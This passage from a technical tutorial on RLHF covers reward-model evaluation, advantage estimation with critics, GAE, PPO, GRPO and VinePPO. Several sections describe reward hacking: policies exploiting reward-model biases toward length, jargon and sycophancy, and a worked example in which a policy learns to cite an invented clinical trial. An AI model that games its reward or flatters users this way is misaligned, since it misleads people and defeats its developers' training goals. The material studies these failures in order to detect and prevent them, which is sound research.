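On average, the reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, and people 20.9%. The models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs. They preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people did about as often, and the models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 13% of those pairs, compared with 39.4% across all five features.

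A reward model can prefer sycophantic responses about as often as people do and still disagree with them on individual pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Three general models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

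The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, the labeller chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. These tendencies are mild, and a list may have been the better format for some questions. But a reward model can easily learn to rely on a feature that is easy to detect and slightly favoured. On the matched pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

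### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. In the new pair, the chosen answer is unchanged and the rejected answer has, for example, added jargon. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such counterexamples per feature, sometimes mixed with a few hundred ordinary comparisons.

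The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
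| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement was clear only for vagueness and jargon. The method tends to overcorrect because its counterexamples always put the feature on the losing answer. This trains the model to penalise the feature even when, as with lists, its value depends on the question. The reward models' preference for lists already matched people's, and reducing it made the match slightly worse.

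Scores on RewardBench hardly moved. Bharadwaj and colleagues see this as good news because the repair did no general harm. But it also means that a change of nearly 30 points in a model's preference for vague answers barely affected its score on a standard benchmark. Matched pairs reveal faults that average accuracy misses, though only in features someone has thought to test. The study covered single English questions, and the researchers did not train a policy with the repaired models.

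### How a small error becomes a large one

A deeper limitation of average accuracy is that it weights each kind of answer by its frequency in the test set, and reinforcement learning changes those frequencies. During training, the policy produces more of whatever the reward model scores highest, including kinds of answer that were too rare in the test set to affect the average.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answers to a medical question. Half are sound and have a true quality of 0.9. Another 49.9% are thin and have a true quality of 0.5. The remaining 0.1% cite an invented clinical trial and have a true quality of 0. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third a score of 1.0.

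The reward model's average error on the policy's answers is $0.001\times1.0=0.001$. If testers draw pairs at random and ignore those where both answers are of the same kind, its accuracy is 99.6%. Yet the policy that maximises this reward cites an invented trial every time. That policy's true quality is 0, compared with an average of 0.70 for the untrained policy and 0.9 for the best possible policy. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, is as large as it can be.

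The KL penalty helps up to a point. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For this example the formula gives the following results.

| $\beta$ | Share of answers citing an invented trial | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 23% | 0.69 |
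| 0.01 | 98% | 0.02 |

Sound answers start out 500 times as common as invented trials, so invented trials outnumber them once they score higher by more than $\beta\log 500$, or about $6.2\beta$. No fixed $\beta$ is safe against a large enough mistake. If the reward model had given the invented trial 2.0, its accuracy would still be 99.6% and its average error only 0.002, but at $\beta=0.10$ the share of invented trials would be 99%.

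Low error does guarantee low regret if it is low enough. If the average error is $\epsilon$ and every kind of answer makes up at least a share $p$ of the test data, the error on any one kind is at most $\epsilon/p$. The policy could lose that much by overrating a bad answer and as much again by underrating the best one, so without a KL penalty

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\epsilon}{p}$$

With $p=0.001$, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. For free text the guarantee is useless in practice, because nearly every possible answer has a probability close to zero. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved general versions of both results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024): a sufficiently low error ensures low regret, but for any fixed error, regret is high on some data distributions, and RLHF-style regularisation does not remove the problem. These results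 describe the worst case, not how often real reward models contain such a mistake.

The example does suggest looking for one among the highest-scoring answers. In a random sample of 100 answers, a tester would expect to find 0.1 invented trials. Suppose the tester instead samples 64 answers to each of 100 similar prompts and reads only the highest-scoring answer to each, a selection method called best-of-n. An answer with an invented trial scores highest whenever the sample contains one, which happens for 6.2% of prompts, so the tester would expect to find about six in the same reading time.

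### An accurate model can be a slow teacher

A reward model can also put every pair in the right order and still be of little use, if it gives all of the policy's answers nearly the same score. The policy gradient depends on how far each score lies from the average. For a single prompt, with answers treated as whole actions, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2}$$

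The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own answers. When it is close to zero, the gradient is also close to zero.

For example, a policy might be equally likely to give any of four answers, whose true qualities are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which puts all six pairs in the right order. Reward model B scores them 0.3, 0, 0.7 and 1, which swaps the two worst answers and orders the other five pairs correctly. With a learning rate of 1 on the answers' logits, one training step raises the policy's average true quality by about 0.001 using model A and about 0.031 using model B.

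Razin, Wang and colleagues developed this argument in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores vary more, and supported this with experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also showed that the best reward model depends on the policy, which a ranking that ignores the policy cannot reveal. For example, a reward model that separates a weak policy's good and bad answers may give all of a strong policy's answers a score of 0.95.

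Multiplying model A's scores by 30 would solve the problem in the example, so a fair comparison of variance first puts both reward models on a common scale, for instance by giving their scores the same overall spread across a broad set of prompts. Some algorithms rescale scores automatically by dividing each one by the standard deviation for its prompt, but this magnifies any random error by the same factor. Variance is also useful only when it reflects differences in quality. Random scores can have high variance, as did the scores from the reward model that favored invented trials.

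### When experts find the work hard to judge

All these tests need someone who can tell which answer is better. That is difficult for some tasks, and those are where a model judge is most tempting, because expert time is scarce. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were substantive, such as different expectations about how well a technique would generalise, but in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal.

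Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

Models did much worse, with accuracies from about 41% to 60%, each uncertain by about ten points either way. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did only narrowly better than chance, and none of the others could be distinguished from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

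Some of the errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, even though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. That is a very small sample, but these pairs resemble reinforcement learning, where a judge's scores matter only for comparing answers to the same prompt. Training can average out random mistakes, but a policy trained on this judge would be more likely to exploit its preference for direct answers by learning to restate the question persuasively.

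The result has several limitations. The labels record ten researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The models also had no equivalent of the discussion stage.

A model can also judge research proposals poorly and still do good research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computation. The model could learn from each experiment before designing the next. A judge scoring an untried proposal has no experimental results to correct its mistakes, and neither does the policy that trains on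 its scores.

### A test procedure

A developer with a few days and some reliable labellers can run most of these checks.

1. Set aside several hundred prompts before training the reward model. Sample answers to them from the policy that will train on it, and have at least three people compare each pair.
2. Measure accuracy and calibration for each type of task, and set the accuracy beside the rate at which people agree with one another. If people agree no more often than chance, improve the labels first, by discussion or clearer instructions.
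3. Build about 100 matched pairs for each feature the policy might exploit, starting with length, formatting and flattery. Compare the reward model's choices with people's pair by pair as well as in total. Show a generative judge each pair in both orders.
4. Sample 64 answers to each of 100 prompts. Have people read the top-scoring answer to each, mixed with randomly chosen ones and without the scores. If the top-scoring answers are no better than the random ones, don't train on this reward model.
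5. On the same samples, measure how much the scores vary within each prompt. Where they barely vary, find out whether the answers really are equally good.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 during training with fresh answers, because both results depend on the policy.

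## Using a value function to assign credit within an answer

A reward model or an answer key gives one score to a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. If a long solution ends in the wrong number, the score doesn't show which line went wrong. The simplest approach gives every token the same advantage, which is the answer's score minus a baseline for the prompt. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when a solution starts correctly and fails later, this penalizes the correct opening as heavily as the mistake. The correct opening also appears in solutions that succeed, so the error averages out, but only over many samples. A value function can reduce the number of samples needed by estimating how much each token changed the expected score.

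### Temporal-difference errors

Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the text before token $t$, $T$ for the number of tokens in the answer, and $R$ for the final score. The formulas below leave out discounting and the KL penalty, so the reward is zero until the last token. The value $V^\pi(s_t)$ is then the average final score when the current policy finishes the answer from $s_t$. Adding token $y_t$ turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$, so for every token but the last, the true advantage is the change in value:

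$$A^\pi(s_t,y_t)=V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$$

Nobody knows $V^\pi$ exactly, so the algorithm uses the critic's prediction $\hat V$ instead. The resulting estimate is the temporal-difference error, which *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, writes out in two cases:

$$\delta_t=\begin{cases}\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)&t<T\\ R-\hat V(s_T)&t=T\end{cases}$$

Only the last error contains the actual score. The earlier errors use the critic's next prediction in place of the future reward, which is called bootstrapping.

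Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from each token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at every step:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-t}\delta_T$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) derives the formula as a weighted average of simpler estimates, which use the actual rewards for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and the critic's estimate for the rest.

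### One failed answer, three settings

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a right-angled triangle with a hypotenuse of 13 and one side of 5. In step 1, the policy finds the other side, 12. In step 2, it multiplies 5 by 12 to get 60, without halving the product. In step 3, it gives 60 as the answer, and the reward is 0. The critic predicts 0.5 before step 1, 0.8 before step 2 and 0.3 before step 3. The last prediction is above 0 because the policy could still correct its mistake. If we treat each step as a single action, the advantages are as follows.

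| Step | Temporal-difference error | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.5$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the missing side | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.025 | +0.3 |
| 2. Forgets to halve | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.65 | −0.5 |
| 3. Answers 60 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With $\lambda=1$, the errors add up to the final score minus the critic's prediction before the step, so the critic serves only as a baseline. All three steps receive a penalty, and the penalty is larger for the correct first step than for the wrong final answer.

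With $\lambda=0$, each step's advantage is its own error. Step 1 gets credit and step 2 gets most of the blame, which matches what happened. But the actual score directly affects only step 3's advantage, so the advantages of the first two steps depend entirely on the critic's estimates.

With $\lambda=0.5$, step 2 gets $-0.5+0.5\times(-0.3)=-0.65$ and step 1 gets $0.3+0.5\times(-0.65)=-0.025$. Step 2, which contains the mistake, gets most of the negative credit, and step 1 ends up close to neutral.

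The −0.5 that step 1 receives at $\lambda=1$ is noise, and averaging over more samples removes it. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time after finding the missing side, step 1 will get +0.5 in 80% of rollouts and −0.5 in the rest. The average is +0.3, which $\lambda=0$ gives immediately. At $\lambda=1$, the value from a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.4 around that average.

### Updating the policy and the critic

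PPO's clipped objective multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio and by the clipped ratio, then takes the smaller product. Suppose a token in step 2 starts with a probability of 0.10, has an advantage of −0.65, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. Training pushes the token's probability down only until it passes 0.08.

Taking the smaller product matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates meant for other tokens might have raised this one's probability to 0.15. The unclipped product is then $1.5\times(-0.65)=-0.975$ and the clipped one is $1.2\times(-0.65)=-0.78$. The minimum is the unclipped product, whose gradient can bring the probability back down, whereas the clipped product is constant here and has zero gradient.

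*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared clipping, a KL penalty, and neither on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random.

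PPO's limit on the probability ratio suits a language model's large vocabulary less well. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping removes its gradient, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. Under PPO, the reward rose and then collapsed, even with $\lambda=1$. Limiting the absolute change in each sampled token's probability, instead of the ratio, made training stable.

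The critic learns by reducing its squared error against a target:

$$L(\phi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2$$

A critic fitted to final scores by minimising squared error learns the expected score, because the average of the targets minimises that error. In the triangle example, those targets are 0 at all three points. Many implementations instead use $\hat A_t+\hat V(s_t)$ as the target, which includes the critic's own earlier predictions whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. With $\lambda=0$, the targets would be 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so training would raise the critic's prediction for the start of the answer even though the answer failed.

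Such a critic can look accurate when it isn't. Qi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the critic's targets its predictions explained. With $\lambda=0.99$, this share rose quickly to nearly 100% because the targets were largely the critic's own output, but training remained unstable. Comparing the critic's predictions with final scores is a better test of its accuracy.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update alone

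A critic used only as a baseline cannot change what the policy learns on average, however bad its predictions are. This follows from the earlier baseline identity, which applies at every position in the answer because each prediction $\hat V(s_t)$ depends only on the text so far and not on the next token.

For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Sampling the first token contributes +0.2 to the gradient for that token's logit, and sampling the second contributes −0.8. The average is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and multiplying both contributions by the same baseline still gives 0, so the baseline cancels out on average. If the baseline were 0.6 after the first token and 0.1 after the second, the average would be $0.16\times(0.6-0.1)=0.08$, and subtracting it would change what the policy learns.

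The baseline can use information beyond the text so far if, given that text, the information is statistically independent of the next token (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *Le Critique*). A reference solution and other answers to the same prompt meet this condition, but later tokens of the same answer and the score of that answer do not.

The order of the updates matters for the same reason. If the critic trained on a batch before the algorithm computed that batch's advantages, its predictions would already reflect how those answers ended. In the extreme case Schulman and colleagues describe, the critic fits the batch perfectly, so every temporal-difference error is zero and the policy learns nothing.

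### Where the guarantee ends

For $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage also contains predictions made after the token. Collecting terms in the GAE formula shows how much they count:

$$\hat A_t=-\hat V(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\hat V(s_{t+l})+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

The baseline identity applies only to the $-\hat V(s_t)$ term. The later predictions depend on which token the policy chose, so errors in them can change the average update. Their weights add up to $1-\lambda^{T-t}$, which leaves $\lambda^{T-t}$ for the actual score. Even with $\lambda = 0.99$, the actual score has a weight of only 37% when 100 tokens are still to come, and 0.004% when 1,000 are.

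Suppose the policy can begin a problem in two ways, and the critic predicts 0.5 for the prompt. Method A succeeds 40% of the time, but the critic gives it 0.8. Method B succeeds 60% of the time, and the critic correctly gives it 0.6. With $\lambda=0$, A gets an advantage of +0.3 and B gets +0.1, so training favours A. With $\lambda=1$, the average advantages are −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B, so training favours B. More rollouts with $\lambda=0$ would only make the policy more certain to choose the worse method. This is why Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than noise.

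If the critic had overrated both methods by the same amount, its comparison of them would still have been right. The critic therefore needs to rank possible continuations correctly, which is hard. Shan and colleagues tested an ordinary critic on sets of possible next segments for the same partial solution. It picked the best of two 60% of the time and the best of eight 20% of the time, compared with 50% and 12.5% for random guessing.

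*SeeUPO* (2026) shows that the bias in the advantage estimate is at most proportional to the critic's largest error. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that waiting $K$ steps before using the critic multiplies the critic's error at that later step by $\gamma^K$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Language model training normally sets $\gamma$ to 1, which removes this reduction, so waiting helps only if the critic is more accurate later in the answer.

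Schulman and colleagues pointed out that a value function adds no bias to GAE only if $\lambda$ is 1 or its predictions for later states are accurate. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that any value function can be used without adding bias. Their derivation correctly removes $\hat V(s_t)$, but the remaining terms still contain the critic's predictions for later states.

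Some bias can still be worth accepting. Yuan and colleagues used a critic trained on final scores to compare four settings of $\lambda$ for the policy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. But in Qi and colleagues' experiment on 1,460 problems, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 made stable training unstable again. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of how to train critics, reports that 1 worked best for the policy in its setting, and Venkatraman and colleagues advise against values below 1 in general. The best setting seems to depend on how good the critic is, and a developer who hasn't checked the critic against final scores has little reason to go below 1.

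### Whether a policy can exploit its critic

Shan and colleagues argue that value functions resist reward hacking because they act as baselines and don't change the objective on average. They describe process reward models, which score each step of a solution, as highly susceptible to reward hacking.

At $\lambda=1$ the contrast is sound. Suppose a process reward model gives every acceptable step 0.9, and training adds these scores to the final reward. A five-step solution collects 4.5 from them, and the same solution padded out to ten steps collects 9, so the policy learns to pad. Changes in a critic's prediction can't build up in this way, because each rise in the prediction has to come back down if the answer fails:

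$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t=R-\hat V(s_1)$$

The total credit across an answer depends only on the final score and the critic's prediction for the prompt, not on its predictions along the way. Schulman and colleagues connect this to a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues on reward shaping, that adding the change in any function of the state to the reward leaves every advantage the same.

The protection against padding depends on how the update uses a network's predictions, not on the type of network. A process reward model trained on sampled continuations already estimates a value function, so it would be as harmless as any critic if used as a baseline. Adding a critic's raw predictions to the reward at every step would encourage padding, just as a process reward does.

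With $\lambda$ below 1, a rise in the critic's prediction and a later fall no longer fully cancel. Suppose a confident opening raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, and 100 tokens later it falls back to 0.5 because the opening made no difference to the final score. At $\lambda=1$, the opening gets an average advantage of zero. At $\lambda=0.99$, the later fall counts for only 37% of its size, so the opening gets +0.19. At $\lambda=0.95$, it gets almost the full +0.3. The policy will learn to write confident openings even though they don't improve the final score.

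Yuan and colleagues saw a critic's errors change a policy's behaviour in this way. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using a fixed rule that checked only the final answer, so the reward did not favour short solutions. They used $\lambda=0.95$ and started the critic from a reward model, as early RLHF systems did. The solutions quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward model had learned to score complete answers, so as a critic it gave low values to unfinished text. Training the critic beforehand on outcomes from the starting policy prevented the collapse in length.

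Under GAE, a critic that predicts too low may shorten answers. A token that ends the answer gets the actual score, while a token that continues it gets a mixture that, when $\lambda$ is low, consists mostly of the critic's predictions. Suppose stopping now succeeds 60% of the time, and checking the work first would raise that to 70%. If the critic predicts only 40% for the answer with the check, a low $\lambda$ makes stopping look better.

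Calling this reward hacking stretches the term, since the policy gains no reward by following the critic's errors. Its final reward stalls or falls, which developers can see if they plot it, whereas exploiting a process reward raises the score and can look like progress. Unlike a frozen process reward model, the critic also keeps learning from new rollouts, so if its targets are final scores, it should gradually stop overrating confident openings that lead to poor answers.

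The setting that provides this guarantee, $\lambda=1$, also limits how precisely the critic can assign credit. A failed answer has a reward of 0 and the critic's predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage $0-\hat V(s_t)$ can never be positive. No step of a failed answer therefore gets credit from that answer, however good the step was. Giving the first step of the triangle solution its +0.3 requires a lower $\lambda$, and training then depends partly on the critic being right.

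A value function also does not protect against errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates answers that cite invented clinical trials, an accurate value function will predict a high score as soon as such a citation begins.

### Predictions that are too high or too low

Even at $\lambda=1$, the critic determines how large the updates are. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time from some point in an answer, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

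| Critic's prediction | Advantage after success | Advantage after failure | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (too low) | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 (correct) | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 (too high) | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.30 |

If the prediction is too high, failures get large penalties and successes get small rewards. A prediction that is too low does the reverse, and failures may go almost unpunished. The expected gradient is the same in all three rows because of the baseline identity. The mean squared advantage, which largely determines how noisy the gradient is, rises by the square of the critic's error, here by $0.3^2=0.09$, or 43%. But the identity describes a single gradient step on fresh rollouts. Once PPO has taken several steps on a batch and begun clipping some tokens, the pushes up and down may not cancel exactly.

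*Start Classifying* measured the imbalance in a critic trained with the usual squared error, using 64 rollouts per AIME 2024 problem and excluding problems that the policy always or never solved. The average advantage was −0.597 for failures and +0.227 for successes, so the average penalty was 2.6 times as large as the average reward. A critic trained by classification instead gave averages of about −0.46 and +0.46. Overestimates matter most on hard problems, because they reduce the advantage of successes, which are rare on those problems and most informative.

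Many implementations normalise advantages across a batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean can remove the imbalance, although *Start Classifying* argues that normalisation leaves it in place, which is true of the division step. With equal numbers of successes and failures, subtracting the mean would change average advantages of −0.597 and +0.227 to −0.412 and +0.412. But subtracting the same number from every advantage in the batch cannot correct errors that differ from prompt to prompt.

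A prediction outside the possible range of rewards can reverse the direction of an update. A critic's output is usually unbounded, and Qi and colleagues found that theirs predicted values below 0 and above 1, although rewards could only be 0 or 1. If the critic predicts 1.2 at a token in a correct answer, the advantage at $\lambda=1$ is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the update makes that token less likely.

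## Choosing between a trained critic and a sampled baseline

An inaccurate critic takes as much memory and computation as an accurate one. Many developers have therefore dropped the critic and instead compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Others have kept it and tried to make its predictions accurate enough to justify the resources it uses.

### Why developers dropped the critic

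The most obvious drawback of a trained critic is its memory use, because it is typically as large as the policy. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic at 112 GB, including the data its optimiser stores. Shan and colleagues calculate from operation counts that the critic also adds 80% to the computation in a training step.

A critic also needs reasonable predictions from the start. A critic initialized from a reward model underrates unfinished text, so each new token looks like an improvement. Under GAE, an early token's advantage also includes the false gains of the tokens after it, so the earliest tokens have the most inflated advantages. This bias led to the collapse in answer length that Yuan and colleagues saw.

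Long answers can also slow the critic's learning when its training targets use a $\lambda$ below 1. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that with $\lambda=0.95$, the final score has a weight of only $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ in the target for a token 100 places before the end. The critic's own predictions make up nearly all the rest. Information about the result therefore moves back through the answer by about $1/(1-0.95)=20$ tokens per round of training. Unless the critic generalises from later positions to earlier ones, that information would need about 400 rounds to reach the start of an 8,000-token answer, while the policy keeps changing.

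On AIME problems, Yuan and colleagues' ordinary PPO scored 5.6%. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%.

### A baseline from other answers

The two common critic-free methods sample $K$ answers to each prompt and use their rewards to set the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save training resources, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

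$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. For an answer that earned 1, the other three average 1/3, so its RLOO advantage is +2/3. For an answer that earned 0, the others average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which are both 0.5 here, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

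Lambert explains that leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient exactly unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that answer. Including it does little harm, since it only multiplies every advantage by $(K-1)/K$, here 3/4, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful answer gets +1 from RLOO and +1.73 from GRPO. Those are 1.5 and 1.73 times what each method gives a success when two of the four answers succeed. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts where most answers succeed or most fail.

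When every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, both methods give advantages of zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups of 16.

Both methods also give every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose all four answers to the earlier triangle problem correctly find the missing side, but two then forget to halve the product. GRPO gives the correct first step an advantage of −1 in the two failures and +1 in the two successes. If the answers are equally long, the updates to the first step cancel out, and the policy learns nothing about that step from this group. If a fifth answer had failed to find the missing side, the correct step would have had a positive advantage on average.

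The original GRPO formula also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. A token in a 1,000-token failure therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token failure, so long failures may be penalized very little. Yue and colleagues weight all tokens in a batch equally, and their score fell from 60 to 53 when they removed this change.

*Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to learning from human feedback, compares its baseline to a "parameter-free value-function". The baseline estimates the value of the prompt but not of any later point in the answer. The estimate is also rough. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, its standard error is 0.29 when it averages three other rewards and 0.13 when it averages 15.

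### Sampling from the middle of an answer

A language model can return to an earlier state exactly when it is fed a partial answer, which agents can't do in most reinforcement learning environments. VinePPO uses this to estimate values without a critic, by averaging the rewards of several fresh continuations from each step, as in the sampled step labels described earlier. The change in this estimate from one step to the next becomes the advantage of every token in the step. The policy does not train on the continuations.

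Estimating values by sampling continuations from the current policy gives the fine-grained credit of $\lambda=0$ without a critic's bias. The estimates are still noisy, however. With the default of nine continuations, the standard error is about 0.17 at a point where the policy succeeds half the time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, with policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both sets. Each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller. The method still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner, with 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time for the larger model, and nine times fewer steps and a third of the time for the smaller. The researchers had tuned the other settings for PPO, which makes the result stronger. Accuracy also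 rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

However, the number of tokens spent on continuations grows with the square of the answer's length. Suppose an answer has 2,048 tokens, and the policy writes four continuations every 120 tokens, each averaging half the length of the answer. The continuations total about 70,000 tokens, or 34 for each token of the answer. For an answer four times as long, the total is 16 times as large.

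The same experiments show why ordinary critics had added so little. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with estimates of the true values, made from 256 continuations per step. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in its targets, which usually counts as good. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one only about as often as chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because endings vary more than openings.

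A critic can explain much of the variation in rewards from prompt difficulty alone. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Rewards of 0 or 1 then have a variance of 0.25, and a critic that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 throughout each answer explains 0.16 of it, or 64%. Because this prediction is the same at every step, it can't identify which steps helped, and the average reward of a group of sampled answers would give much the same baseline. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO critics distinguish one answer from another but fail to track changes in value within an answer, a pattern it calls value flattening.

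### Pretraining the critic

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, repairs the critic in two ways, one of which is value pretraining. Before reinforcement learning begins, value pretraining freezes the policy, samples answers from it, and trains the critic on their final scores. The critic's error falls quickly at first, as its predictions reach the right range, then more slowly as it learns which tokens matter. Continuing into the slower phase can help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. The researchers attribute the drop at 150 steps to possible overfitting.

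The other repair uses separate settings of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic learns with $\lambda=1$, so the final score's weight in its targets no longer shrinks with distance from the end of the answer. The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. With both repairs, VC-PPO reached the 41.9% on AIME given earlier, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. When answers could be twice as long, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

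Without the separate settings, VC-PPO scored 29.4%, the same as the earlier run with $\lambda=1$ for both networks, so the loss probably came from a noisier policy update and not from fading targets. The ablation in *VAPO* tests fading more directly. Removing the separate settings lowered its AIME score from 60 to 33, which Yue and colleagues attribute to rewards decaying before they reached early tokens.

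*VAPO* keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each answer:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

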